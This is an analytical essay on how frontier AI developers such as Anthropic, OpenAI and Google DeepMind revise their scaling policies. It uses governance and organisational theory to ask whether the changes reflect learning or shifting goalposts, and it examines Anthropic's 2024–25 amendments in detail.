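# Revisions of frontier AI scaling policies: reflexive learning or shifting goalposts?

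## What are frontier scaling policies, and who can change them?

A frontier scaling policy is a document in which a developer of the most capable AI models states which abilities would make a model dangerous, how it will test for them, and what it will do if it finds them. "Scaling" means making models more capable by training them with more computing power and data. Anthropic calls its policy a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. These three policies deal with catastrophic harms, while other rules cover lesser harms. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the threshold at the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

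METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023. Anthropic published the first such policy that September, and OpenAI followed in December. At the AI Seoul Summit, a meeting of governments and companies in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish similar policies by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with a published policy as of December 2025.

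Each developer writes its own policy, applies it to its own models and can revise it. Zhu (2026) tried to collect every public version of these policies for *Silent Revision* and found that seven of the twelve developers have published at least two labelled versions. Laws in California and the European Union now impose duties related to these documents, but developers still write them.

### One commitment, step by step

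Scaling policies work through if-then commitments, which are promises of the form "if a model can do X, we will have safeguard Y in place or will not proceed". The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, explains the appeal of this structure in *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*. Developers don't have to pay for heavy protections before a model needs them, and a concrete trigger makes it harder to delay those protections once a model does. Version 2 of OpenAI's policy illustrates this structure in its rule on biological and chemical weapons.

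It starts from OpenAI's concern about terrorism by non-state actors using a known biological or chemical agent. A sufficiently helpful model could make such attacks more likely and more frequent.

OpenAI derives a capability threshold, which it calls "High", from this threat. A model reaches the threshold when it gives a novice, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, enough help to create a known biological or chemical threat. The help counts only if it adds something meaningful to what the novice could have done with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Because that year is fixed, OpenAI cannot discount a model's help at this step by arguing that rival models now offer the same.

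OpenAI then evaluates the model with automated tests, deciding beforehand which scores would indicate that it may have crossed the threshold. The tests cover five stages of making a weapon, from the first idea to release of the agent, and include practical matters such as troubleshooting laboratory work. OpenAI tests a variant that hardly ever refuses, since an attacker would try to get round the model's refusals. It treats the results as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because better ways of drawing them out keep appearing. Where the automated scores leave doubt, OpenAI can add "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or attempts by human experts to extract dangerous help. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of OpenAI leaders, then decides whether the model has crossed the threshold. It considers the scores but isn't bound by them, because the policy allows for "holistic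 judgment".

A "High" finding requires two kinds of safeguards. OpenAI must protect the model against theft, with strict access limits and regular outside security audits. Before any external release, it must also guard against misuse. It can do this by training the model to refuse harmful requests and resist attempts to trick it, by monitoring what users do, or by restricting access to trusted users. The Safety Advisory Group then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A competitor clause allows OpenAI to adjust the level of safeguards it requires if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

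If the safeguards fall short, OpenAI does not release the model. The group can ask for more evidence or propose a narrower release, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. Development can continue in the meantime, provided the security controls are in place. If a model reaches the higher "Critical" threshold, OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In biology, a model is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent, or if it can carry out the whole engineering process without human intervention. This pause commitment was hypothetical until 1 September 2026, when OpenAI first designated a model as Critical, in cybersecurity, in *Path to Astra*.

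A revision can change any part of such a commitment. OpenAI could keep the prohibition on release word for word and still make it less restrictive by redefining "novice", moving the baseline from 2021 to a later year, or accepting weaker proof that the safeguards work. It could also tighten the rule by changing the same parts. Readers who check only the consequence clause, where the promise sounds strongest, will therefore miss these changes.

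The other developers' policies use similar terms but differ in content. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve policies, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. The thresholds also differ in kind. Google DeepMind describes its "critical capability levels" in words, while xAI at first relied on numerical benchmarks. One of xAI's conditions for releasing a system was a dishonesty rate below 50% on a test called MASK. METR's counts cover the policies as of the end of 2025, and several developers have published new versions since.

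### The versions so far

Zhu dates every labelled version using the developers' own pages and archived copies, and records what each developer published to explain the change. A redline is the full text with every edit marked.

| Developer | Version | Date | Developer's account of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First version |
| | 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Changelog |
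| | 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Itemised entry in version history |
| | 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Redline |
| | 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Announcement in prose |
| | 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Redline |
| | 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Redline |
| | 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Redline |
| | 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Redline |
| OpenAI | Beta | 18 December 2023 | First version |
| | 2 | 15 April 2025 | Changelog of twelve items |
| Google DeepMind | 1.0 | 17 May 2024 | First version |
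| | 2.0 | 4 February 2025 | Announcement in prose |
| | 3.0 | 22 September 2025 | Announcement in prose |
| | 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | List of changes in the document |
| xAI | Two drafts, then three versions | 10 and 20 February, 20 August and 30 December 2025; 30 June 2026 | None |
| Meta | 1.1 and 2 | 3 February 2025; 7 April 2026 | Changelog |
| Microsoft | 1 and a 2026 version | 8 February 2025; February 2026 | Changelog |
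| Naver | 2024 version and 2.0 | 17 June 2024; 7 July 2026 | Prose |

Zhu's collection ends in September 2026, so the table would not include any version published later that year. Constantin (2026) reported on 18 August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that a rewrite was under way, but no finished version 3 of the Preparedness Framework has come to light since. In May 2026, OpenAI published a companion document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to show how its practices align with the new laws. OpenAI (2026) said then that the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach.

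Version numbers are a poor guide to how much changed. Zhu counts 86 changes between versions 2.2 and 3.0 of Anthropic's policy that alter what a commitment requires or add a new one, and five between 3.0 and 3.1. Developers also replaced nine files without changing the version label, mostly to correct typography or links. Zhu classes two of those edits as substantive, both in a file that Meta replaced in March 2025. One of them changed which models the whole framework covers.

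### Who may amend them

OpenAI describes its procedure in the most detail. The Safety Advisory Group reviews a proposed change to the Preparedness Framework and makes a recommendation, which then follows the same process as a decision to release a model. "OpenAI Leadership", which the policy defines as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates, decides. Leadership also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair. The policy states that the group has no power to "filibuster", and Leadership may decide without it.

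The board's role comes mostly after a decision has been made. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and require reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. The board can therefore undo an amendment, but the procedure does not require its prior consent. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes an even looser process for decisions on individual models, in which the advisory group "may" review them and the committee, now part of the OpenAI Foundation's board, may oversee them.

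Anthropic (2026) explains each revision in its public version history and promises to log all further changes there and in a changelog inside the policy. The history does not name the body that approves amendments, but it records a larger role for the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who can appoint some of the company's directors. Since version 3.2, the Trust can request external review of Anthropic's Risk Reports, in which the company estimates the danger from its models. The Trust also approves Anthropic's choice of reviewers and receives regular briefings. These powers concern how well Anthropic carries out the policy, and none of them would let a trustee block a new version.

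Outsiders have less information about who governs Google DeepMind's framework. According to METR, all twelve frameworks, including Google DeepMind's, provided for updates in December 2025. An earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework named three councils with a part in governance, but Zhu notes that a later one refers only to an "appropriate governance function". A reader cannot tell from that phrase whether the people who approve a safety decision are board members, the managers who want the model released, or people who report to those managers.

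Based on the developers' descriptions, none of these arrangements requires the agreement of anyone outside the company's structure. Developers can also change their rules for making revisions. Microsoft, for example, first committed to discussing possible improvements to its framework every six months, then changed this to at least every twelve months in its 2026 version.

### Revision was part of the plan

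The developers never presented these policies as fixed. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) described the policy as "a living document", and the company kept the phrase in version 2, along with a promise to review the text at least once a year. Anthropic uses the same words for its own policy and says it expects to make further changes as it learns how the policy works in practice. In version 2.1, it also made a general commitment to re-examine its capability thresholds each time it moves to a new set of required safeguards.

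Developers have good reasons for writing the policies this way. A developer making an if-then commitment has to describe a danger that no existing model poses and prescribe a defence that nobody has built. The Frontier Model Forum points out that nuclear engineers can estimate risk from the failure rates of components, whereas AI developers have little history to draw on and rely heavily on expert judgement. Some commitments were incomplete from the outset. In 2025, OpenAI wrote that a Critical model would require a halt until the company had specified adequate safeguards. It had not yet specified any, and it said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

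Developers fill blanks of this kind late, when the fate of a valuable model depends on the answer. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would rewrite its framework and disclosed that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports the company's explanation that its models were approaching or crossing thresholds in a document much of which dates back to 2023. OpenAI also said that it was strengthening its safeguards and had paused some training. The timing is consistent with a company keeping its promise to update the rules before they were needed, or very nearly so, but also with one that had found the old rules inconvenient. A developer's decision to change its policy doesn't show which explanation is right, even if the developer had always said it would make changes.

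On the first reading, these companies are learning. They wrote rules for models that did not yet exist, got some of them wrong, and are correcting them as evidence comes in, so a policy unchanged since 2023 would be more worrying than a revised one. On the second reading, they are moving the goalposts. They made promises when those promises were easy to keep, and they rewrite them when a model is ready and a rival is close behind.

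## What would count as reflexive learning, and what as shifting the goalposts?

Either reflexive learning or shifting the goalposts could explain the same edit, such as a higher capability threshold. Outsiders cannot observe the motive, but they can read the new text and the developer's account of the revision, and see what else was happening at the time. Theories of governance and organisation give some guidance on what evidence each process would leave in that public record. These theories concern environmental policy, economic management, schools and the space shuttle, so each needs some adapting before it applies to a scaling policy.

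### Reflexive governance

Feindt and Weiland (2018), in *Reflexive governance*, trace the concept to the German sociologist Ulrich Beck, who argued that the success of modern institutions produces large changes that in turn affect those institutions. Industry creates wealth but also causes nuclear accidents and climate change, which industrial society cannot deal with by its own established standards. Beck called this "self-confrontation". "Reflexive" here is closer to "reflex" than to "reflection", because a society can run into its own side effects without anyone thinking about them.

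Voß, Kemp and Bauknecht (2006) distinguish an unthinking and a thoughtful kind of reflexivity in *Reflexive governance*, the closing chapter of a book on sustainable development. First-order reflexivity, the unthinking kind, means having to deal with the side effects of one's own earlier actions. Much environmental protection is of this kind, since governments repair damage from development that they promoted. In second-order reflexivity, people recognise that their way of solving problems keeps producing new ones, and they deliberately change how they define problems, set goals and choose measures. In practice this means experimenting, looking further ahead, combining different kinds of knowledge, and letting the people affected help to set the goals.

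A scaling policy already involves first-order reflexivity, because a company writes it to contain dangers that its own products create. Patching the policy after a failed test or an accident is also first-order. A revision reaches the second order only if the developer also examines what keeps producing the dangers, such as how fast it trains new models or the fact that it judges its own test results. An outsider would then expect the developer to state an earlier assumption, explain what showed it to be wrong, and change how it will make later decisions, rather than only change the number in an existing threshold.

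Stirling (2006), in *Precaution, Foresight and Sustainability*, distinguishes reflexivity from reflection. As Feindt and Weiland explain it, people who govern something reflect on it when they attend to the full range of its attributes, and are reflexive when they also take in other people's perspectives and values and act differently as a result. Voß and colleagues quote a more demanding version from Stirling, in which those who govern must recognise that their appraisals are shaped by many things, "including by commitments to the interventions that they ostensibly inform".

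By this standard, a thorough evaluation can be reflective without being reflexive. A company might run every known test for biological risk and report the uncertainties honestly, yet never ask whether its wish to release the model influenced its choice of tests, pass marks and experts. A reflexive revision would deal with that influence, for instance by letting someone with no stake in the release make those choices.

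Brian Wynne, a sociologist of science, studied institutions that announced they had learned and then kept the same assumptions. British scientific bodies had long blamed public opposition to nuclear power and genetically modified crops on a "deficit" of public knowledge. In 2000 a House of Lords committee dropped that explanation and called for two-way dialogue, and bodies from the Royal Society to the European Commission followed. Wynne (2006), in *Public Engagement as a Means of Restoring Public Trust in Science*, argues that institutions kept reviving the deficit explanation in new forms. They now said the public lacked trust, or an understanding that science cannot offer certainty, or knowledge of the benefits. Each version left the institutions' own conduct out of the discussion. Wynne thought the institutions were sincere but deceiving themselves.

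Definitions played a large part in this. Experts defined the risk of nuclear power as deaths from the radiation that plants release in routine operation. This excluded waste disposal, uranium mining and nuclear weapons, so people who objected on those grounds appeared to misunderstand the risk. When social scientists criticised this approach as dogmatic, scientists recast the criticism as a milder one, that they were reluctant to communicate.

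A developer following the same pattern would respond to its critics with a longer, clearer policy and a promise of more transparency, without changing its definition of severe harm or its position as judge of its own models. In *Public uptake of science* (1993), Wynne had earlier described reflexivity as systematic exploration of the prior commitments that frame knowledge. A developer can revise its policy frankly and explain the changes well without systematically exploring those commitments.

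### How deep the learning goes

Reflexivity is hard to observe from outside, so it helps to break it into stages. *Ecological reflexivity* distinguishes recognition, rethinking and response. *Theorizing reflexivity and transformative change in marine governance* describes a similar sequence, from a trigger through learning to the capacity to enact change. A revised scaling policy is the response. Recognition and rethinking happen inside the company, and its account of the revision may be the only public evidence of either.

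The best-known account of the middle stage comes from Chris Argyris and Donald Schön, whose *Organizational Learning* (1978) describes two ways of correcting an error. In single-loop learning, an organisation's members change what they do but keep the goals and assumptions behind it. In double-loop learning, they change the goals or assumptions too. Argyris compared single-loop learning to a thermostat that turns on the heat whenever the room falls below 68 degrees Fahrenheit. Double-loop learning would mean asking whether 68 is the right setting.

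How people frame a problem affects which kind of learning they think they need. Stirling (2014), in *From Sustainability to Transformation*, gives the example of poor farmers facing drought. If the drought is a passing shock, they can store surplus food and go on farming as before. If it is part of a lasting change in climate, investing in new farming practices is likely to do more good than storage. A developer has a similar choice when a safeguard is late. It can treat the delay as a one-off and hire more engineers, or it can conclude that dangerous capabilities will keep arriving before the safeguards do, and rethink either its training schedule or its promise.

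Argyris and Schön thought that organisations did too little double-loop learning, but the concept is a poor guide to whether a developer has kept a promise. A company that shifts the goalposts has changed its goals, so its revision will look like double-loop learning to anyone who checks only how fundamental the change was.

Peter Hall's *Policy Paradigms, Social Learning, and the State* (1993), a study of British economic policy in the 1970s and 1980s, provides a finer scale of three orders of change, based on what policymakers altered. The last column of the table gives invented examples of each order for a scaling policy.

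| What changes | Hall's British cases | Equivalent in a scaling policy |
|---|---|---|
| First order: the setting of an instrument | Adjusting interest rates or the annual budget | Raising the test score that triggers further checks |
| Second order: the instrument itself | A new system of monetary control in 1971; cash limits on public spending in 1976 | Replacing a fixed test score with the judgement of a panel |
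| Third order: the goals and their ranking | The move from Keynesian to monetarist policy, which put inflation ahead of unemployment | Replacing the aim of releasing only safe models with the aim of being no more dangerous than rivals |

Hall found that officials made most of the first-order and second-order changes themselves, in response to experience. The third-order change, by contrast, followed policy failures that had damaged the authority of the Keynesian experts. The argument spread to the political parties, the press and the financial markets, and the 1979 election then brought in a government committed to the new approach. Technical evidence could not settle the argument because the two sides disagreed about what a successful policy would achieve.

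Scaling policies have no comparable arena, because a developer can change the goal as freely as a pass mark. Hall's work suggests that a developer making a third-order change in good faith would first invite wider debate, perhaps by publishing a proposal and answering objections. Readers have reason to be suspicious if the company announces a new goal in the same tone as a new pass mark.

### Planned adaptation: the American limits on fine particles

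Regulators outside AI have also had to make rules under uncertainty and improve them later. In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (2010), Lawrence McCray, Kenneth Oye and Arthur Petersen looked for good examples of this in American environmental, health and safety regulation. They defined planned adaptation as committing in advance to re-examine a rule and systematically producing the knowledge that the re-examination will need. They found few programmes that did both.

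The American limits on fine particles in the air come close to the definition of reflexive learning. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set limits that protect public health with an adequate margin of safety and to review them every five years. An independent committee of scientists advises on each review, and the agency must explain any important departure from that advice. In 1997 the EPA set its first limits on particles of 2.5 micrometres or less, which are small enough to reach deep into the lungs. The annual limit was 15 micrograms per cubic metre.

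The agency relied heavily on two studies. One followed about 8,000 adults in six American cities for 14 to 16 years and found a death rate 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the cleanest. The other covered about half a million people. Industry groups objected that the researchers would not release their data, which included confidential medical information, and that nobody could explain how such low concentrations of pollution killed people.

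The Clinton administration kept the new limits and arranged to test the evidence behind them. The EPA promised to complete another full review before imposing any controls under them. Congress funded a research programme and had the National Research Council, an independent scientific body, set its priorities. The Health Effects Institute, which the EPA and the motor industry fund jointly, obtained the confidential data and appointed a separate team to reanalyse them. In 2000 that team reported that the main findings held up.

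This is planned adaptation because the EPA accepted the re-examination before it knew the result. The reanalysis might have undermined the limits, and the body that commissioned it got half its funding from an industry that would have welcomed that outcome.

The EPA finished the review in 2006, four years late. It tightened the daily limit but left the annual limit at 15, although its scientific advisers had recommended 13 or 14. A federal court sent the annual limit back in 2009 because the agency had not adequately explained its choice, and the EPA lowered it to 12 in 2012. During the next review, in 2018, the agency's head dismissed a panel of about twenty specialists who were to help the advisory committee. Former members of the panel met on their own the following year and recommended a stricter limit, but the EPA kept the annual limit at 12 in 2020. It lowered the limit to 9 in 2024.

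Politicians still interfered with the review, but planned adaptation gave outsiders a standard to hold them to. The normal review process was well known, so the dismissal of the panel stood out, and a court could enforce the duty to give reasons.

The Clean Air Act also restricts which reasons count when the EPA sets these limits. In 2001 the Supreme Court confirmed that the agency may not consider the cost of compliance, so high costs cannot justify a looser limit. States can consider costs afterwards, when they decide how to meet the limits.

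Developers' promises to review their policies every year are the first half of planned adaptation. For the second half, a developer would have to say in advance which findings would lead it to tighten or relax a threshold, fund research that could produce those findings, and let someone else check the results. Outsiders would then see revisions based on answers to questions the company had asked in an earlier version of its policy. Over several rounds, they would also expect some of those answers to go against the company's commercial interest.

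### Explanations that do not need learning

Organisations also write and change rules for other reasons. John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that many organisations adopt formal rules because outsiders expect them to, and practise "decoupling", keeping the rules separate from daily work so that neither disrupts the other. Their later research on American schools became the standard example. They found that schools carefully certified teachers and classified pupils but seldom inspected lessons.

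A company would rarely need to loosen a scaling policy that was fully decoupled from its practice. Publicly weakening rules that constrain nobody would gain it nothing and might damage its reputation. Outsiders would see an impressive text that stayed the same or grew, vague arrangements for checking compliance, and no sign that the policy had ever delayed a model. An open loosening is therefore some evidence that the old rule had force, because it suggests that somebody at the company expected to have to keep the commitment or worried about breaching it publicly. Such worries are more reasonable now that, as Zhu observes, California and the European Union treat these documents as instruments of accountability.

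Nils Brunsson's *The Organization of Hypocrisy* (1989) describes how organisations facing incompatible demands can satisfy one group with talk and decisions and another with actions. A developer under pressure from both safety advocates and investors might publish stricter principles while speeding up its releases. As a sign of this, an outsider would look for policy language that is firm in the opening statement of principles but discretionary in the clauses that govern a release.

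Zhu applies decoupling to companies' accounts of their revisions. A company that cares about appearances will describe what it has added and say less about what it has relaxed, so weakenings should be silent changes more often than strengthenings. Zhu found this pattern, but it does not prove an intention to conceal. As Zhu points out, the people who write changelogs may simply be keen on the new instruments.

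Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the 1986 space shuttle disaster, contains an explanation that does not depend on appearances. In a large organisation, each department sees its own part of the work, and reports lose detail as they move upwards, so nobody sees all the ways the organisation has departed from its own rules. Vaughan called this structural secrecy. If it explains silent changes, the people who write a changelog list the changes they meant to make and overlook the others, and they should overlook strengthenings about as often as weakenings. Structural secrecy alone therefore has difficulty explaining Zhu's lopsided result, though it could still explain many of the individual omissions.

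Vaughan is better known for another idea from the same book, the normalisation of deviance. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, and the designers had assumed that hot gas would not damage them. In 1981, after the second shuttle flight, engineers found that gas had eroded one of the rings. They studied the damage, concluded that the ring still had a margin of safety, and accepted the erosion as a known risk. When later flights came back with more damage, they judged it against the damage they had already accepted. On the evening before Challenger's last launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying in the cold, but their managers overruled them. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven people on board died.

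Vaughan found that managers had mostly followed the safety rules, although many people concluded that they had broken them to keep to a schedule. Over five years, the managers' idea of an acceptable risk had shifted through a series of decisions argued on technical grounds.

A scaling policy that drifted in this way would look reasonable at every step. Each revision would be a small change to the previous version, and the developer could cite real test results or a release that had caused no harm. Readers would notice the drift only if they compared the latest version with the first. Harmless releases are also weak evidence of safety. If every release carried a 1% chance of catastrophe, a developer would still have about a 90% chance of getting through ten of them without one.

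Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of science, worked on a related problem in the 1960s and 1970s. When a prediction fails, scientists usually keep the theory and change a supporting assumption. Lakatos argued that they were entitled to do this if the change led to new predictions, at least some of which turned out to be right. He called a series of such changes progressive. He called a research programme degenerating if scientists only explained away one failure after another.

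Two examples come from astronomy. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, Urbain Le Verrier proposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it and calculated where to look. Observers found Neptune there in 1846. Le Verrier later proposed another unknown planet, Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit, but nobody ever found it. An astronomer who then claimed that Vulcan was too dark to see would have protected Newton's theory without predicting anything.

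A developer makes factual claims when it sets a capability threshold, for example that a model below a certain score gives a novice no serious help with a weapon. Evidence can refute those claims, even though it cannot refute a promise as it would a theory. Suppose a model passes that score and the developer replaces the threshold. By Lakatos's standard, the revision is progressive if the developer introduces a better test and says which results would trigger the safeguards next time, and degenerating if it explains only why this model doesn't count. A well-known weakness of this standard is that Lakatos set no deadline for a degenerating programme to recover, so a developer can always ask its critics to wait for one more version.

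### Whose reflection counts?

In *Caution! Transitions ahead*, Elizabeth Shove and Gordon Walker (2007) criticised transition management, a Dutch form of reflexive governance that tries to steer whole sectors, such as energy, towards sustainability. They asked who the managers were and on whose behalf they acted. Somebody has to decide where the system begins and ends, whom to invite, and when to reflect, and those decisions are political even if the managers present them as technical.

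Later research supports this objection. Feindt and Weiland review studies in which established players dominated the agenda of transition management, and others in which wealthier and better-educated people dominated public participation. They also describe McNutt and Rayner's study of the network of organisations that shapes Canadian policy on agricultural biotechnology. People with close ties in such a network are unlikely to raise doubts that would threaten their relationships, while those with looser ties are freer to question things but have little trust in each other. Feindt and Weiland conclude that a body with the power to steer the whole process would probably want "constrained reflexivity at best".

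The objection is especially strong for scaling policies because the developer chooses the evidence, the experts and when to reflect, and can use the language of learning to defend a decision it made for other reasons. Stirling describes policymakers using the term "sustainability" in this way, to justify commitments that had quite different motives.

Arie Rip raised a different difficulty in a 2006 chapter on the ironies of reflexive governance. People who govern have to cut debate short and act as though they were in control, even when they know their control is partly an illusion. A developer that gave full weight to every doubt about its capability thresholds would never settle on one. To set a firm threshold, it has to claim more confidence than it has. It will probably need to revise the threshold later, and the revision will look like a retreat.

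Voß and colleagues accept this point and call it the efficacy paradox. They don't think anyone can resolve it, but they suggest ways to work with it. One is to alternate between open exploration and firm decisions, which people then test and revise. Another is to run several strategies side by side and compare their side effects. Developers' differing policies might serve as an experiment of the second kind, provided somebody compared the results and developers did not simply copy the least burdensome policy.

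Voß and colleagues' reply to the problem of power is less convincing when applied to AI companies. They concede that people misuse reflexive arrangements and that opportunism and rhetoric occur in practice. They propose to judge the process by whether people with diverse perspectives can take part as equals. They also argue that even selfish participants learn, because nobody who has to defend a position in public can safely ignore a good point from the other side.

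That argument depends on participants having to defend themselves by appealing to something they share, such as a political decision or public acceptance. A developer that can publish a new version of its policy without anyone's agreement is under much less pressure to do so. Journalists and employees may get it to respond, but they cannot make it delay the revision until the debate ends.

### When a company learns that a promise costs too much

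None of these theories of learning establishes what a company ought to learn to do. Hall defined learning as a deliberate attempt to adjust the goals or techniques of policy in response to experience and new information. A company could meet this definition with changes that benefit only itself, even if they harm others.

Suppose a developer promises not to train models beyond a certain level until it can protect them from theft by a foreign intelligence service. A year later, its security team reports that the work will take three more years. Competitors are moving ahead, and the company drops the promise. It has learned from experience, and it has also loosened its commitment. The revision corrects a mistake if the goal is to stay among the leading companies. But if the goal is to keep dangerous models from being stolen, the company has found no mistake to correct, because the danger is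 as great as it was when the company made the promise.

This differs from plain learning because the security team discovered how much the protection would cost, which is not evidence about the risk. A company may have good reasons not to pay that much. But the original commitment would have been mistaken on its own terms only if the team had found that the protection didn't work, or that a stolen model would be far less dangerous than the company had feared.

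Arguments about rivals are harder to classify as learning or as shifting the goalposts. A developer may say that if it stops alone, a less careful company will reach the same capabilities first, so keeping the promise would make the world more dangerous. This claim about risk could be correct, but it also suits the developer, and no one can run the experiment that would test it. Stirling's warning about appraisals applies because the people assessing the danger of stopping want to continue.

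Outsiders can at least ask whether the company has learned anything new about its rivals. If it already had competitors when it made an unconditional promise, their existence is not new information, but evidence that they are closer or more reckless than it had assumed would be. The company could publish that evidence.

A developer could also admit that it had promised more than it was willing to pay for. In doing so, it would name a false assumption and explain what exposed it, which is much of what reflexive governance requires, but the revision would still loosen the policy. The Clean Air Act offers a model for making such a revision honestly, because it bases pollution limits on health evidence and leaves costs to be debated separately. A developer could likewise keep the original safeguard in its policy and explain why it is not meeting it. Readers would then know how much protection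 the company had thought necessary and how much of it they were getting.

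## What did Anthropic change in 2024 and 2025, and what reasons did it give?

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in October 2024, thirteen months after first publishing it, and amended it twice in the spring of 2025. The policy centres on AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that get stricter as models become more dangerous. ASL-2 was the baseline for all of Anthropic's models until May 2025. ASL-3 combines a deployment standard against misuse with a security standard against theft of the model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy.

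Zhu counts 79 material changes between versions 1.0 and 2.0. Of these, 47 weakened or removed a commitment, ten strengthened one and 22 were new. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, has eleven entries for version 2.0, most of which give a reason. On Zhu's stricter count, Anthropic fully identified 26 of the 47 weakenings but only four of the ten strengthenings. This revision is the one exception to the pattern of weakenings being identified less fully than strengthenings, though ten strengthenings is a small number. Only 12 of the 79 changes went entirely unmentioned, but Zhu counts the change to the pause commitment among them.

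### New rules for testing

When it published version 2.0, Anthropic disclosed four ways it had fallen short of version 1.0. It had finished its latest evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. It had replaced the autonomy tasks named in the policy with others it thought better, although the policy could be read as requiring an amendment first. Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as having it reason step by step. And in one domain, Anthropic had not designed its tests to provide the required buffer, which meant triggering a warning while a model would still need a sixfold increase in scale to become dangerous. Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk.

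Anthropic drew two lessons from these four cases, that its policy needed more flexibility and that it needed to track its compliance better. For the missing techniques, it changed its practice and began to track such gaps. In the other three cases, it changed the rule. It doubled the interval to six months, removed the ambiguity about the tasks, and replaced the sixfold buffer with informal forecasts because it could not reliably measure such a buffer.

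Anthropic's reason for the longer interval was that the three-month deadline had pushed its teams to test often at the expense of testing thoroughly and improving their methods. A company can only learn this kind of thing by running the process, which supports the learning reading. On the loosening reading, Anthropic missed a deadline and gave itself a longer one.

The policy's figures allow a rough estimate of the change's effect. Anthropic runs a full assessment when a model's "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms, has grown fourfold. The calendar deadline is there to catch improvements made after training, such as better prompting, which Anthropic informally estimates are equivalent to a threefold increase in compute each year. At that rate, they add a factor of about 1.3 in three months and 1.7 in six. Combined with the fourfold growth, a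 model could improve by a factor of about 5 between full assessments under the old rule and about 7 under the new one. The old buffer was a factor of 6. These estimates are too crude to show that six months is unsafe, but a company that cannot measure its safety margin has a reason to test more often, and Anthropic chose to test less often. If its later, slower evaluations brought out abilities that the rushed ones had missed, the teams were right about the deadline.

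Version 2.0 also dropped tests fixed in advance. Anthropic now has to make an "affirmative case" that a model is far enough from each capability threshold. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the case is good enough. Anthropic argued that fixed tests could miss new risks or be stricter than the danger required, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. This is a second-order change on Hall's scale.

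In May 2025, Anthropic applied the ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 after concluding that it could not clearly rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for chemical and biological weapons. This is the best kind of evidence against the worry that two executives who want to release a model will find the case for it persuasive, because on this occasion they did not.

Anthropic explained another change less fully. In version 1.0, a model able to survive and copy itself without human help would have triggered stricter safeguards. In version 2.0, Anthropic turned that trigger into a "checkpoint", which prompts more testing and faster preparation. It wrote that it had chosen the original trigger to have some threshold while it worked out what the threats were, and that it now believed these abilities would not require ASL-3. Anthropic therefore identified the assumption it had dropped,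 which many revisions don't do, but it didn't say what had shown the assumption to be wrong. Outsiders could check whether there was any such finding if they had the threat analysis behind the decision. However, Anthropic also added a threshold for models that can speed up AI research itself, which restricts work it has strong commercial reasons to pursue.

### The pause commitment

In version 1.0, Anthropic wrote that "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build models faster than it could meet the safety procedures for their level. In version 2.0, it promised instead to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures that were quicker to put in place, such as blocking some of the model's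 answers or storing its weights on an isolated network, provided these measures gave the same level of assurance as the ASL-3 standard.

Zhu compares these two passages and codes the change as a silent weakening. Anthropic does not list the change in its changelog, where it writes that it is maintaining "our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards. A reader who relied on the changelog would therefore conclude that the pause commitment had not changed significantly.

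However, Zhu's comparison stops at the interim measures. In the same section of version 2.2, Anthropic promises not to train any model that matches or exceeds one that requires the ASL-3 security standard. It says it will compare the two during training, and if the new model reaches that level, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard". The changelog entries for versions 2.1 and 2.2 list no edit to this passage, so it probably dates from version 2.0. Zhu also quotes the passage when coding the 2026 revision that removed it.

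The pause therefore survived in 2024, but it covered fewer situations. Under version 1.0, a delay in either kind of safeguard could stop training. Under version 2.2, a lack of protection against misuse cannot stop training, because Anthropic specifies that meeting the security standard is enough to continue. Anthropic can also release a model with interim measures. It can still take harsher steps, including withdrawing a model or deleting its weights, but says these "should rarely be necessary". Zhu is right that the commitment became weaker and that Anthropic did not announce the change, but Zhu's entry could give the false impression that Anthropic gave up pausing in 2024.

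This change can reasonably be seen as learning. If nobody outside the company can use or steal a model, a lack of safeguards against customer misuse does little harm during training, and pausing then would add little safety. The new text is also more exact about when a pause is required. But it removed the pauses a company would most expect to face, since safeguards against misuse are new technology and could easily be late. On the day it published version 2.0, Anthropic said its ASL-3 deployment safeguards were still under development, though none of its models needed them at the time.

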